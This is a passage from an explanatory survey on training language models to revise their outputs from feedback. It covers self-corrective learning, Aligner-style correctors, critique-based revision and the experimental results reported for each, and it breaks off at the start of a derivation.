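# Training language models to correct outputs from feedback

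## What is a trained corrector, and what does it work from?

A large language model normally gives its first attempt as its answer. A corrector is a language model that takes a task, a draft answer and usually some feedback on the draft, and writes a revised answer. For example, a coding assistant might fix its own program after reading a failed test, or a chatbot might revise a summary after a user says it left something out. Most current language models will attempt a revision if prompted. In a trained corrector, developers have tuned the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) specifically for revising. Many papers call this model a refiner.

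Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, wrote the idea down as two probability distributions. A generator, p₀(y | x), produces a draft y for a task x. The corrector is then

p(y′ | x, y, f)

a distribution over revisions y′, given the task, the draft and the feedback f. The chance that the whole system ends at a particular answer is a sum over every draft the generator might have written:

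p(y′ | x) = Σ p₀(y | x) · p(y′ | x, y, f(y))

That sum is intractable, so in practice the system samples one draft and one revision of it. It can also use y′ as the next draft and revise it again.

### One draft, several kinds of feedback

One of the arithmetic problems in the paper concerns a woman who grooms two dogs every day, at 20 minutes a dog. How many hours does she spend on this in 30 days? The generator answered with a short program:

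```
a=20*2
b=a*30
answer=b
print(answer)
```

The program printed 1200, the number of minutes. The corrector added a line that divides by 60, so the program now prints 20.

It did this with f empty, so it had to detect that something was wrong, find the error and choose the repair without help. If f were a score, with 0 for a wrong answer, the corrector would know that something was wrong but would still have to find the error and choose the repair. A message from a compiler or interpreter, the programs that translate and run code, usually gives a line and a type of error, but it would not help here because the faulty program runs without raising an error. A test result showing 1200 where the correct answer is 20 would be more useful, since the ratio suggests the missing conversion. A written critique such as "the total is in minutes; divide by 60" can supply all three pieces of information,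 leaving the corrector little to do except carry out the instruction. But a critique can also be mistaken. If it said to multiply by the number of dogs once more, the corrector would have to check the critique against its own interpretation of the problem.

Scores can also be used to choose a corrector's training examples, a procedure Welleck and colleagues named self-corrective learning. In their main experiments, they scored each program 1 if it printed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and used the scores only to choose examples, never as input to the corrector.

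The same researchers also trained correctors that read written feedback. On a mixed set of arithmetic problems, the generator alone got 49.0% right, a corrector without written feedback raised this to 74.3%, and one with written feedback raised it to 81.8%. About 25 of the 33 points gained therefore required no written feedback. The remaining seven or so should count for less, because GPT-3, the OpenAI model that wrote the critiques, could see the correct solution even at test time, and some of the solution may have leaked through its comments. Later sections call a critic with this kind of access a privileged teacher. On a task of writing sentences around required keywords, where a simple program listed the missing words, written feedback raised keyword coverage only from 94.6% to 95.9%.

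### Generator, critic and corrector

A critic is a model or person that comments on a draft without rewriting it. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) separates the critic from the corrector. Its critic splits a long answer into single claims, retrieves evidence for and against each one, and computes the probability that the claim is true. It then passes the claims that look false or unverified, along with the related evidence, to a second model, which rewrites the answer. This corrector can be any model that follows instructions, and it is not trained for correction.

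The feedback in that system is outside feedback, meaning it comes from something other than the revising model, such as a person, a second model or a compiler. Revising without outside feedback is self-correction, even if the model first critiques its own draft.

A trained corrector may be a separate model from the generator. It can then be small, and it can repair the output of a generator whose weights its developers cannot change. Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector of 1.3 billion parameters on the drafts of a generator of the same size, then used it to correct an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which has roughly 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on the arithmetic set rose from 84.9% to 90.9%. However, the test favored the corrector, which received only incorrect drafts and so could not spoil a correct answer.

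The alternative is to train one model to write a draft and then, with the draft in its prompt, revise it. This avoids running a second model but makes results harder to interpret, because training changes the drafts as well as the revisions. A better final answer may come more from a better first draft than from skill at correcting.

### The training methods in brief

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model inputs paired with target outputs and adjust the weights to make the targets more probable. For a corrector, they minimize −log p(y′ | x, y, f), where y′ is the good revision.

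Reinforcement learning needs no target because the model writes its own revisions, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks a final answer or runs tests. The second form is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as the newest stage in language model training.

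Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a version of reinforcement learning that many of the later experiments use. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. (Reinforcement learning papers often call that network a critic too. It writes no critiques.) GRPO drops the network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

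Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four revisions passes the tests and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage A is about 1.7 and each failure's is about −0.6, so the update shifts probability toward the successful revision. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) takes this weakness as its starting point.

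The best-known form of preference optimization, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and called DPO, trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without reinforcement learning. For a corrector, the pair might be two revisions of the same draft. Training widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Lambert points out that the gap can widen even when both probabilities fall, if the rejected output's probability falls further.

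These methods also differ in where their data come from. On-policy data are outputs of the model in its current state ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model as a rule for choosing outputs). Off-policy data come from people, other models or an earlier version of the same model. GRPO is designed to be on-policy, though large training runs use slightly outdated data to save time. DPO is off-policy by default, and supervised fine-tuning on a fixed collection usually is too. The difference matters especially for correctors, because a fixed collection of flawed drafts contains the mistakes of whoever wrote them. A model may learn to repair those mistakes while its own drafts contain different ones, which is a case of distribution shift.

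### What a revision can do to an answer

Where answers are simply right or wrong, a revision has four possible outcomes. A correct answer can stay correct or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become correct or stay wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed these outcomes across 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, after asking each to revise its answers without outside feedback. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems:

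| | Revision correct | Revision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft correct | 186 (stays correct) | 44 (harmful flip) |
| Draft wrong | 381 (recovery) | 708 (stays wrong) |

Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The model repaired 35.0% of the wrong drafts (its recovery rate) but overturned 44 of the 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, because it repaired 122 answers but damaged 159 others. The net change in accuracy depends on both rates and on how many drafts were right to begin with.

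### Why researchers turned to training

Early in 2023, it seemed that prompting might be enough, without training a corrector. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticized it, and rewrote it using the criticism, repeating the last two steps up to four times. Each prompt included a few examples. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. In dialogue, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

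Mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0.2 points or none. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than five points. Prompting also could not give weak models a skill they lacked. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, often repeated its draft or generated an invented conversation, even when the researchers gave it correct feedback.

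*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then examined the gains that earlier work had reported on reasoning problems. Several of those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, but a procedure that never revises a right answer cannot make one wrong. Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 fell to 75.1% after one round of review, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a commonsense quiz, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The models could not tell which of their answers needed changing, and asking them to look for problems made them more likely to find some.

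They also found a flaw in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, which was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly require all of the concepts, although the feedback prompt did. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the revised drafts in the original study, and a round of self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

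Those results describe models from 2023, and self-correction has improved since. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that prompted self-correction helped overall on every benchmark. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. On logic puzzles whose solutions a model can verify line by line, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Zhang likewise found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Prompting still does harm on some tasks, so there is much left for training to improve.

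### Using a critique, or just revising well

A model trained this way might learn to use a critique, or it might learn to revise well regardless of what the critique contains. Measuring accuracy after revision does not show which of these it learned.

A model can correct its answer even when it misidentifies its mistake, as in a transcript that Huang and colleagues printed as a successful correction. The problem asks for the cost of gift bags at $2 each, with 16 invited guests and 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. GPT-3.5 removed the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. When asked to find its mistake, it identified the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest as the error, although the problem states that figure. It then recalculated and got the right answer, $24, which counts as a recovery in the table of outcomes despite the wrong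 diagnosis.

Madaan and colleagues saw something similar when they read 35 successful revisions and found that the feedback was partly incorrect in a third of them. They took this as a sign of resilience, and it may be, but we would expect the same from a model that solves the problem again and makes little use of the feedback. Their comparison of feedback types gives mixed evidence on how much the feedback matters. When asked to speed up programs, ChatGPT optimized 23.9% of them on the first try, 24.8% after revising with no feedback, 26.0% with a vague request for efficiency and 27.5% with specific advice, so more than half of a small gain needed no specific advice. But when the task was to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, revision without feedback failed completely.

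In the notation above, a model uses feedback only if p(y′ | x, y, f) changes when f changes and the task and draft stay the same. Otherwise, it is correcting itself or answering from x alone, and the critic has no effect. The model also needs to judge whether the feedback is right. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from feedback in words, warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including the wrong ones. A training set in which every critique is accurate cannot discourage this, because a model that follows every critique makes the same revisions as one that follows only the correct ones. On tasks the model could have solved unaided, it can also earn full marks while ignoring the critique.

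## How is a corrector trained on pairs of flawed and improved outputs?

The most direct way to train a corrector is to show it flawed drafts next to better answers to the same tasks. People rarely write enough of these pairs for training, so developers spend most of their effort making them. How they make the pairs affects which mistakes the corrector learns to fix and how much of a draft it learns to keep.

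### Self-corrective learning

Welleck and colleagues introduced self-corrective learning, which builds its pairs from the models' own outputs. It needs a set of tasks and a value function v, a program or classifier that scores an output. The first step below happens once, and the others repeat.

1. The generator writes several outputs for each task. The value function scores them, and they all go into a pool.
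2. Within each task, the procedure pairs every output y with every output y′ that has a higher score.
3. It draws a sample of these pairs, favoring large improvements and small edits.
4. It trains the corrector on the sample, with y as the draft and y′ as the target, by minimizing −log p(y′ | x, y, f).
5. The corrector revises drafts from the pool, and its scored revisions join the pool.

The sampling rule in step 3 is

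P(x, y, y′) ∝ exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′)) / Z(y)

Here s measures how similar the two outputs are, α weights improvement, β weights similarity, and Z(y) is the total over all corrections available for draft y.

Suppose the task is to write a sentence containing the words dog, park, bench, sit and walk, and the score is the share of those words that appear. The draft "A dog plays in a park" scores 0.4. With α = β = 2 and some invented similarities, the rule gives:

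| Possible target | Score | Similarity | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog sits in a park. | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 33% |
| A dog sits on a bench in a park after a walk. | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 49% |
| After a walk, we sit on a bench and watch a dog cross the park. | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 18% |

A sentence with only one of the words would score below the draft, so it could not be a target. The last two sentences in the table are equally good answers, but the rule selects the one closer to the draft almost three times as often. Without the similarity term (β = 0), they would be equally likely, and the corrector would be trained on more examples in which the target bears little resemblance to the draft.

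In the arithmetic experiments, every program scored either 1 or 0, so each training pair consists of a wrong draft and a correct program that scores 1 point higher. Because the improvement is the same for every pair, the improvement term cancels out, and only similarity affects which pairs are sampled.

### What the 2022 experiments found

In these experiments, the generator and corrector were both GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the corrector started from the fine-tuned generator's weights. Welleck and colleagues tested the corrector in two ways, once revising every draft and once revising only the wrong ones, which requires knowing the correct answers. The same corrector produced both results, so the gap between them comes from correct drafts that it made wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

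| Problems | Generator alone | Every draft revised | Only wrong drafts revised | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple word problems) | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 98% | 1% |
| Multitask (four arithmetic sets) | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17% | 35% |

On GSM8K the score more than doubled, exceeding the 18.80% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-Neo with twice as many parameters. GPT-4 scored above 90% on these problems a year later, so the absolute scores are now only of historical interest. The harm rate is still instructive. The corrector changed about a third of the few right answers it received into wrong ones, probably in part because its training pairs never included a right answer that should be left unchanged.

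Written feedback added 7.5 points on the Multitask set, but only 2.6 points (from 79.80% to 82.35%) when the corrector revised only wrong drafts. The critic could see the reference solution and wrote "Correct" when a program was right, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which answers to leave alone, and much less from advice about how to repair the others.

The researchers then removed parts of the procedure, again revising only wrong drafts:

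- Without the requirement that the target score higher than the draft, Multitask accuracy fell from 78.24% to 62.35%. On the keyword task, coverage fell from 94.55% to 91.76%, barely above the generator's 91.38%.
- Without step 5, in which the corrector adds its own revisions to the pool, GSM8K accuracy fell from 23.96% to 17.60%.
- With pairs drawn at random instead of by the sampling rule, Multitask accuracy fell by only one point, to 77.25%.

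The exponential formula mattered least, although it is the most elaborate part of the method. Step 5 probably helped because a generator that solves one problem in twelve seldom produces a correct program to use as a target. Once the corrector can solve some of the problems the generator doesn't, those problems yield training pairs too.

The method also worked where answers are not simply right or wrong. The researchers trained a corrector for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, using a toxicity classifier as the value function. With the corrector, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. The chance was 4.4% for a version of GPT-2 trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

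### Aligner: one corrector for many generators

A chatbot's answer to an open question has no simple test of correctness. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trained correctors on answers paired with their revisions. Several open models answered about 27,000 questions, and GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. Answers that already met this standard were left unchanged. The resulting dataset had 50,000 examples.

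Call an original answer y₀ and its revision y₁. The corrector minimizes −log p(y₁ | x, y₀), with no feedback in the input. The justification starts from the sum over drafts in the previous section. The probability that the whole system produces y₁ is at least as large as any one term of that sum:

p(y₁ | x) ≥ p₀(y₀ | x) · p(y₁ | x, y₀)

Taking −log of both sides gives an upper bound on the system's loss. The generator's factor does not depend on the corrector's weights, so training the corrector lowers the bound without access to the generator. Developers can therefore train the corrector once and apply it to any model's outputs, including those of a model they can use only through a paid API.

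Ji and colleagues trained the corrector in two stages. They first trained it to copy the original answer, then trained it on the revisions so that it learned when and how to change the original. The copying stage improved the final corrector, but they found it difficult to determine how much of the data to use for it.

They used correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to revise the outputs of 11 generators. On two sets of safety-related questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%. The abstract reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% across all the generators, but that number matches the average for two dialogue tests, one of empathy and one of reasoning. The average gain on the safety-related questions was 21.9%.

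Correction made some answers worse. The same corrector lowered the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6% on one of the safety sets, and all three correctors slightly lowered GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Prompting was also competitive with the corrector for a generator as strong as GPT-4. When GPT-4 criticized and revised its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, more than with the corrector, but harmlessness rose by only 15.3%.

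### Stream Aligner: correcting each sentence

If a corrector is applied only to complete answers, an early mistake may already have spoiled the rest of the answer. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the corrector after each sentence instead. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the answer ends or reaches a length limit.

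Each training example has a question q, the answer so far a, the next sentence y₀ and an improved sentence y₁. The loss is −log p(y₁ | q, a, y₀). GPT-4 and two large open models wrote the improved sentences after being told to "rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." This data includes sentences that the corrector should leave unchanged, unlike the data for self-corrective learning with right-or-wrong scores.

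When a 2-billion-parameter corrector was placed after Llama2-70B-Chat, the results depended heavily on how many rounds the loop ran. GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with the originals, and the score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. After seven rounds, the corrected answers led by 41.2 points on helpfulness and 36.0 on harmlessness. But at six of the eleven stopping points tested, they lost more often than they won on harmlessness, by as much as 32.7 points. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation, which is a reason to be cautious about the favorable results too.

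The mathematics results are easier to interpret because each problem has a known answer. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by about 3.5 points. One with 70 billion parameters, as large as the generator, raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds. Lou and colleagues conclude that the generator supplies most of the ability and the corrector only has to steer it. Perhaps, instead, neither corrector could learn much more from the training data, since some of the models that wrote the improved steps were no stronger than the generator.

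### Where the pairs come from

Pairs sampled from the generator contain its actual mistakes, at roughly the rates it makes them. But they can only show repairs that the generator or corrector already produces some of the time, so a problem that neither ever solves contributes no pairs.

Some developers take both the flawed and the improved outputs from existing collections of good and bad answers. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, paired unsafe answers with safe answers to the same question, and for one dataset they used every such pair. This takes little effort, but nobody wrote the safe answer as a revision of the unsafe one, and the two may have almost no text in common. A corrector can therefore do well on such data by ignoring the draft and writing a safe answer from scratch. The similarity term in self-corrective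 learning discourages this.

Human editors do start from the draft, but their edits create the opposite problem. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators edit 14,461 model answers after reading other people's comments on them. A model trained on these edits often returned the draft unchanged. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning scores a model on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the editors had kept most of the tokens, so copying was correct nearly everywhere. To counter this, the researchers added a second dataset that pairs good edits with bad ones. Half of the bad edits were unchanged copies, and in the other half an annotator had ignored the comments and followed personal opinion. Whether copying is a useful starting point, as in *Aligner*, or a failure, as here, depends on how strongly the later training rewards changes.

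Editing by hand is also slow, so a stronger model often does it instead. For *Aligner*, people and models both did the editing. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, uses only a model as editor. An internal system translates a text, a stronger language model edits the translation, and the new model learns to make the same repair. The editor can also be a model with more information rather than a stronger one. In an early example, *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a model that draws graphs of causes and effects, and gave one of them extra information about the graph. When the plain version repeated itself and the informed version did not, the two graphs became a training pair. The resulting corrector reduced repeated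 entries from 2.11 to 1.25 per graph. In all these cases, the corrector can learn repairs that its generator would never have found, but it can also learn the editor's mistakes and preferences.

Developers can also insert errors into a good answer, or ask a model for a bad one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had a model write bad answers for about half of the 17,522 items in VELI5, a dataset for testing and training factual correctors. Inserted errors are plentiful, and when the original answer is known, it serves as the correction. The risk is distribution shift, because the errors a program inserts may differ from the errors a model makes.

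### Why inserted errors taught so little

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this risk under favorable conditions. They trained three small models on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with a one-sentence admission of the mistake and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss, so the models learned to recognize and repair errors but not to make them.

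The researchers had designed the inserted errors to resemble real ones. They collected 100 multiplication solutions with errors from each model after training it on clean solutions only, then generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same points. The artificial errors included an exact match for at least 95% of the real ones. The trained models nevertheless handled the two kinds very differently:

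| Model and task | What was measured | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Repaired | 99% | 40% |

Overall accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points for all three models. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of them and did not rise for the third.

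Missing examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the training data contained almost all the real errors. Where an error occurs also matters. An inserted error lands at a random point, often one the model would have handled correctly, so the model gives the wrong step a low probability. Real errors occur where the model gives the wrong step a high probability, so it may well repeat the error when asked to redo the step. Qwen2.5 did this in a quarter of the cases where it failed to repair a real multiplication error. A later section explains how reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training on the model's current mistakes.

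Training on verified corrections of real errors may not make a model better at recovering from errors. In a small experiment, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) replaced a quarter, half or all of a model's usual training updates with supervised training on such corrections. The more corrections a model was trained on, the better it predicted new ones. But when it had to continue from a flawed partial solution, it reached the right answer less often than a model with none of the replacements. The test had only 20 to 25 questions, most of which the models could already solve, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that training loss can be a misleading measure of how well a corrector works.

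### Does a small corrector still help a strong generator?

The results with GPT-3 gave the early case for small correctors. Welleck and colleagues took the GPT-Neo corrector, trained only on GPT-Neo's drafts, and gave it the wrong GSM8K answers of other generators:

| Generator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 8.57% | 24.22% | 17% |
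| GPT-3 | 6.96% | 24.30% | 19% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 36.80% | 45.00% | 13% |

The corrector repaired a similar share of each model's errors, though slightly less of the best model's. Training on the instruction-tuned model's own drafts raised the final accuracy only from 45.00% to 45.92%, so differences between the generators' mistakes did not matter much here. But these tests left every correct draft unchanged. If the corrector had revised those drafts too, the 35% harm rate calculated above would have removed about 13 of the instruction-tuned model's original 37 points of accuracy, more than the eight it gained. The harm rate on that model's drafts may have been lower, but the example shows why a stronger generator, which leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to damage, is harder to help.

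The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes work by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models did. Li studied self-correction, but a small outside corrector would face the same hard errors and be less capable than the stronger model that made them.

When a corrector based on GPT-2 revised every output of the instruction-tuned GPT-3, including the good ones, measured toxicity fell by more than 90%, from 0.275 to 0.023. Removing an insult takes much less knowledge than solving a problem the generator got wrong. The results of *Aligner* on GPT-4 fit this pattern, as harmlessness improved greatly while truthfulness fell slightly. *Stream Aligner* shows that a small corrector can also help a larger model with mathematics, but only by a few points.

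More recent work has moved the corrector into the generator. Campbell and colleagues attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of six kinds of harm, and another adapter chooses which one to use. The adapters reuse the generator's computation on the conversation, so no second model is needed. However, they require access to the generator's weights, and one of *Aligner*'s main advantages is that it does not. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) describes a still smaller module, with 34 million parameters, attached to a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4.65 billion. The module learns first from correct answers, then from pairs of a correct answer and the base model's own wrong one. It adjusts the probability of each next token as the model writes, to try to prevent errors instead of repairing a draft.

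Model size still seems to matter when a correction requires several steps. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links in their answers work. Although the feedback was accurate and specific, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model not specially trained for the task, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were dead, compared with 0.6% for the larger GPT-5.1. Training might fix this, but the experiment did not include a trained corrector.

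Training may add little for easier repairs. Campbell and colleagues compared their trained adapters with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same 2- and 8-billion-parameter models and found that both removed harmful content about equally well. Developers of a new corrector should therefore compare it with a prompted model of the same size, as well as with the uncorrected draft.

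## What do models learn from critiques written by people?

Most correctors in the previous section learned from a flawed draft and a better answer, without an explanation of the difference. A person can supply that explanation by commenting on the draft. Developers have used these comments in two ways. One is to train a corrector to read comments, so that it can act on new ones later. The other is to use each comment once to get a better answer, then train the generator to give that answer on its first attempt.

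### Learning to act on a comment

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) trained a corrector for a model that writes scripts, which are partly ordered lists of steps toward an everyday goal. One script, for seeing an alligator, allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. A user might comment, "Get in a car before driving." The corrector has to translate this general rule into a specific edit, which a simple program then applies to the script.

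For training data, the researchers asked crowdworkers to explain a script's error as if to a five-year-old, and to specify the edit that would fix it. This produced 1,542 examples, of which 843 went into training and 545 into testing. The corrector was a version of T5, an older Google model, with 11 billion parameters. The researchers counted how often its edit exactly matched the crowdworker's:

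| Comment in the corrector's input | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The comment written for this script | 38% |
| None (a second corrector, trained without comments) | 3.5% |
| An irrelevant comment, taken from a similarly worded script | 3% |

Exact matching understates accuracy. When the researchers read 50 of the failures, about half were rewordings of the reference edit or acceptable alternatives, which would put the true figure near 70%. Exact matching also puts the corrector without comments at a disadvantage. Scripts in an early sample had about two mistakes each, but each target was a single edit, so that corrector could fix a real mistake and still be marked wrong because the crowdworker had a different one in mind.

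The last row is good evidence that the corrector used the content of the comments. But it doesn't show whether the corrector could recognize a bad comment, because a model that ignored the irrelevant comments would have scored about as low as one that followed them.

The researchers wanted comments general enough to reuse. They stored each comment in a memory with its script, and when a new script closely resembled a stored one, they gave the corrector the old comment. They tested this on 72 scripts made by altering existing ones, for example by replacing a bus with a train. Exact matches rose from 6.9% with no comment to 16.7% with a retrieved one, compared with 22.2% when the corrector received the right comment directly. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers built these scripts to resemble earlier ones.

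In conversation, people often comment on mistakes without being asked. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, used chats in which a person responded to a bad reply by saying what was wrong with it. For instance, if a chatbot abruptly stopped talking about fruit, the user might complain and ask to return to the topic. They trained a corrector with 3 billion parameters to produce a replacement reply written by a person, given the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint.

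Real users seldom write replacements, so the researchers kept only a fifth of the labels in their dataset, which left 1,376 human-written replies. They then added what they called self-corrections, cases in which the chatbot's next reply after a complaint was a good one. The scores below measure word overlap with human-written replies on new topics, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training data | Complaint included | Complaint removed |
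|---|---|---|
| Human-written replies | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| Human-written replies and self-corrections | 21.8 | 19.0 |

The complaint helped, but the extra examples helped more. The complaint's effect may look small partly because word overlap is a crude measure, since two good replies may share few words.

Shi and colleagues used the corrector to make training data for the chatbot itself. For each bad reply, the corrector wrote 60 candidates, and a classifier trained to predict user satisfaction chose one. They discarded complaints that gave the corrector little useful information, such as "You are talking nonsense!", and kept about 62%. In live conversations, people judged 33.2% of the original chatbot's replies to be good. The share rose to 39.4% after training on the human-written replies alone and 41.9% with the full procedure, though the overall rating of the conversations did not improve.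 Adding a method that also trains the chatbot to avoid bad replies raised the share to 45.5%, and the overall rating rose too.

They also tried a prompted corrector of the same size. On the validation data, the chatbot built with it had an overlap score of 14.2, compared with 16.7 for the chatbot built with the trained corrector. This is some evidence that training the corrector helps, but the higher-scoring chatbot had also learned directly from human-written replies, which may explain part of the gap.

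### Does a critique help more than a second try?

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI collected critiques and revisions on a much larger scale for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Paid labelers read a passage, a request to summarize one aspect of it, and several answers written by models. For each answer, they wrote one critique per flaw, in order of importance, and graded how serious each flaw was. After each critique, they revised the latest version of the answer to fix that flaw. In one example, an answer described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision added "in the video game Minecraft" and left the rest unchanged.

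The training set had 14,323 of these revisions for summaries by topic and 19,194 for other tasks. A single model learned to answer, judge answers, write critiques and revise. The researchers removed the critique from half of the revision examples, so the model also learned to revise without one.

They then tested five models of increasing capability. Each wrote an answer, then revised it with and without a critique.

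- The smallest models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision. When the researchers required them to revise, they did especially badly with a critique.
- The larger models improved their answers both ways. A critique gave better results than revising without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it judged most helpful.
- Even that advantage may disappear when the computing cost is equal. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

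The model being tested had learned to act on critiques written by people, but all the critiques in this test were its own. Labelers found human critiques helpful considerably more often than the best model's critiques, so the model might have gained more from human critiques.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, measured how well a prompted model revised text based on human comments. They first checked which models could follow a simple request, such as removing the word "jerk" from a sentence full of insults and changing nothing else. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced the exact target 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2%. The correctors of Tandon and Shi, which had 11 and 3 billion parameters, made good use of comments after training. The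 tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but training probably mattered most for models that could not follow a comment when prompted.

The researchers then had the instruction-tuned version of the largest model revise summaries of Reddit posts. An annotator had written a comment on the most important flaw in each summary. Other people compared the revisions with the drafts and checked whether they fixed that flaw:

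| Revision | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The comment made the model much more likely to fix the flaw, but had a smaller effect on which summary people preferred. If 50% means no improvement, revising without the comment gave about two thirds of the gain in the second row. One reason may be that 77% of the comments concerned missing information. A revision that adds any detail can please readers, even if it omits the detail the annotator wanted. In a separate test, the longest of five revisions beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the revision the model chose as best did so only 56% of the time.

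### Using each comment once

These revisions were a step in a training method that Scheurer and colleagues call imitation learning from language feedback. In the notation of the earlier sections, it works as follows:

1. The generator writes a draft y for each task x.
2. A person writes a comment f on the draft.
3. A corrector writes several revisions y′ from the task, the draft and the comment.
4. A language model is asked whether each revision incorporates the comment, and the revision with the highest probability of "yes" is kept.
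5. The generator trains on the chosen revisions by minimizing −log p(y′ | x).

Developers can then repeat the process with new drafts. Step 5 leaves out the draft and the comment, so the generator learns to write better first drafts and doesn't need feedback when it is used.

The justification begins with an ideal distribution of answers, in which better answers are more probable:

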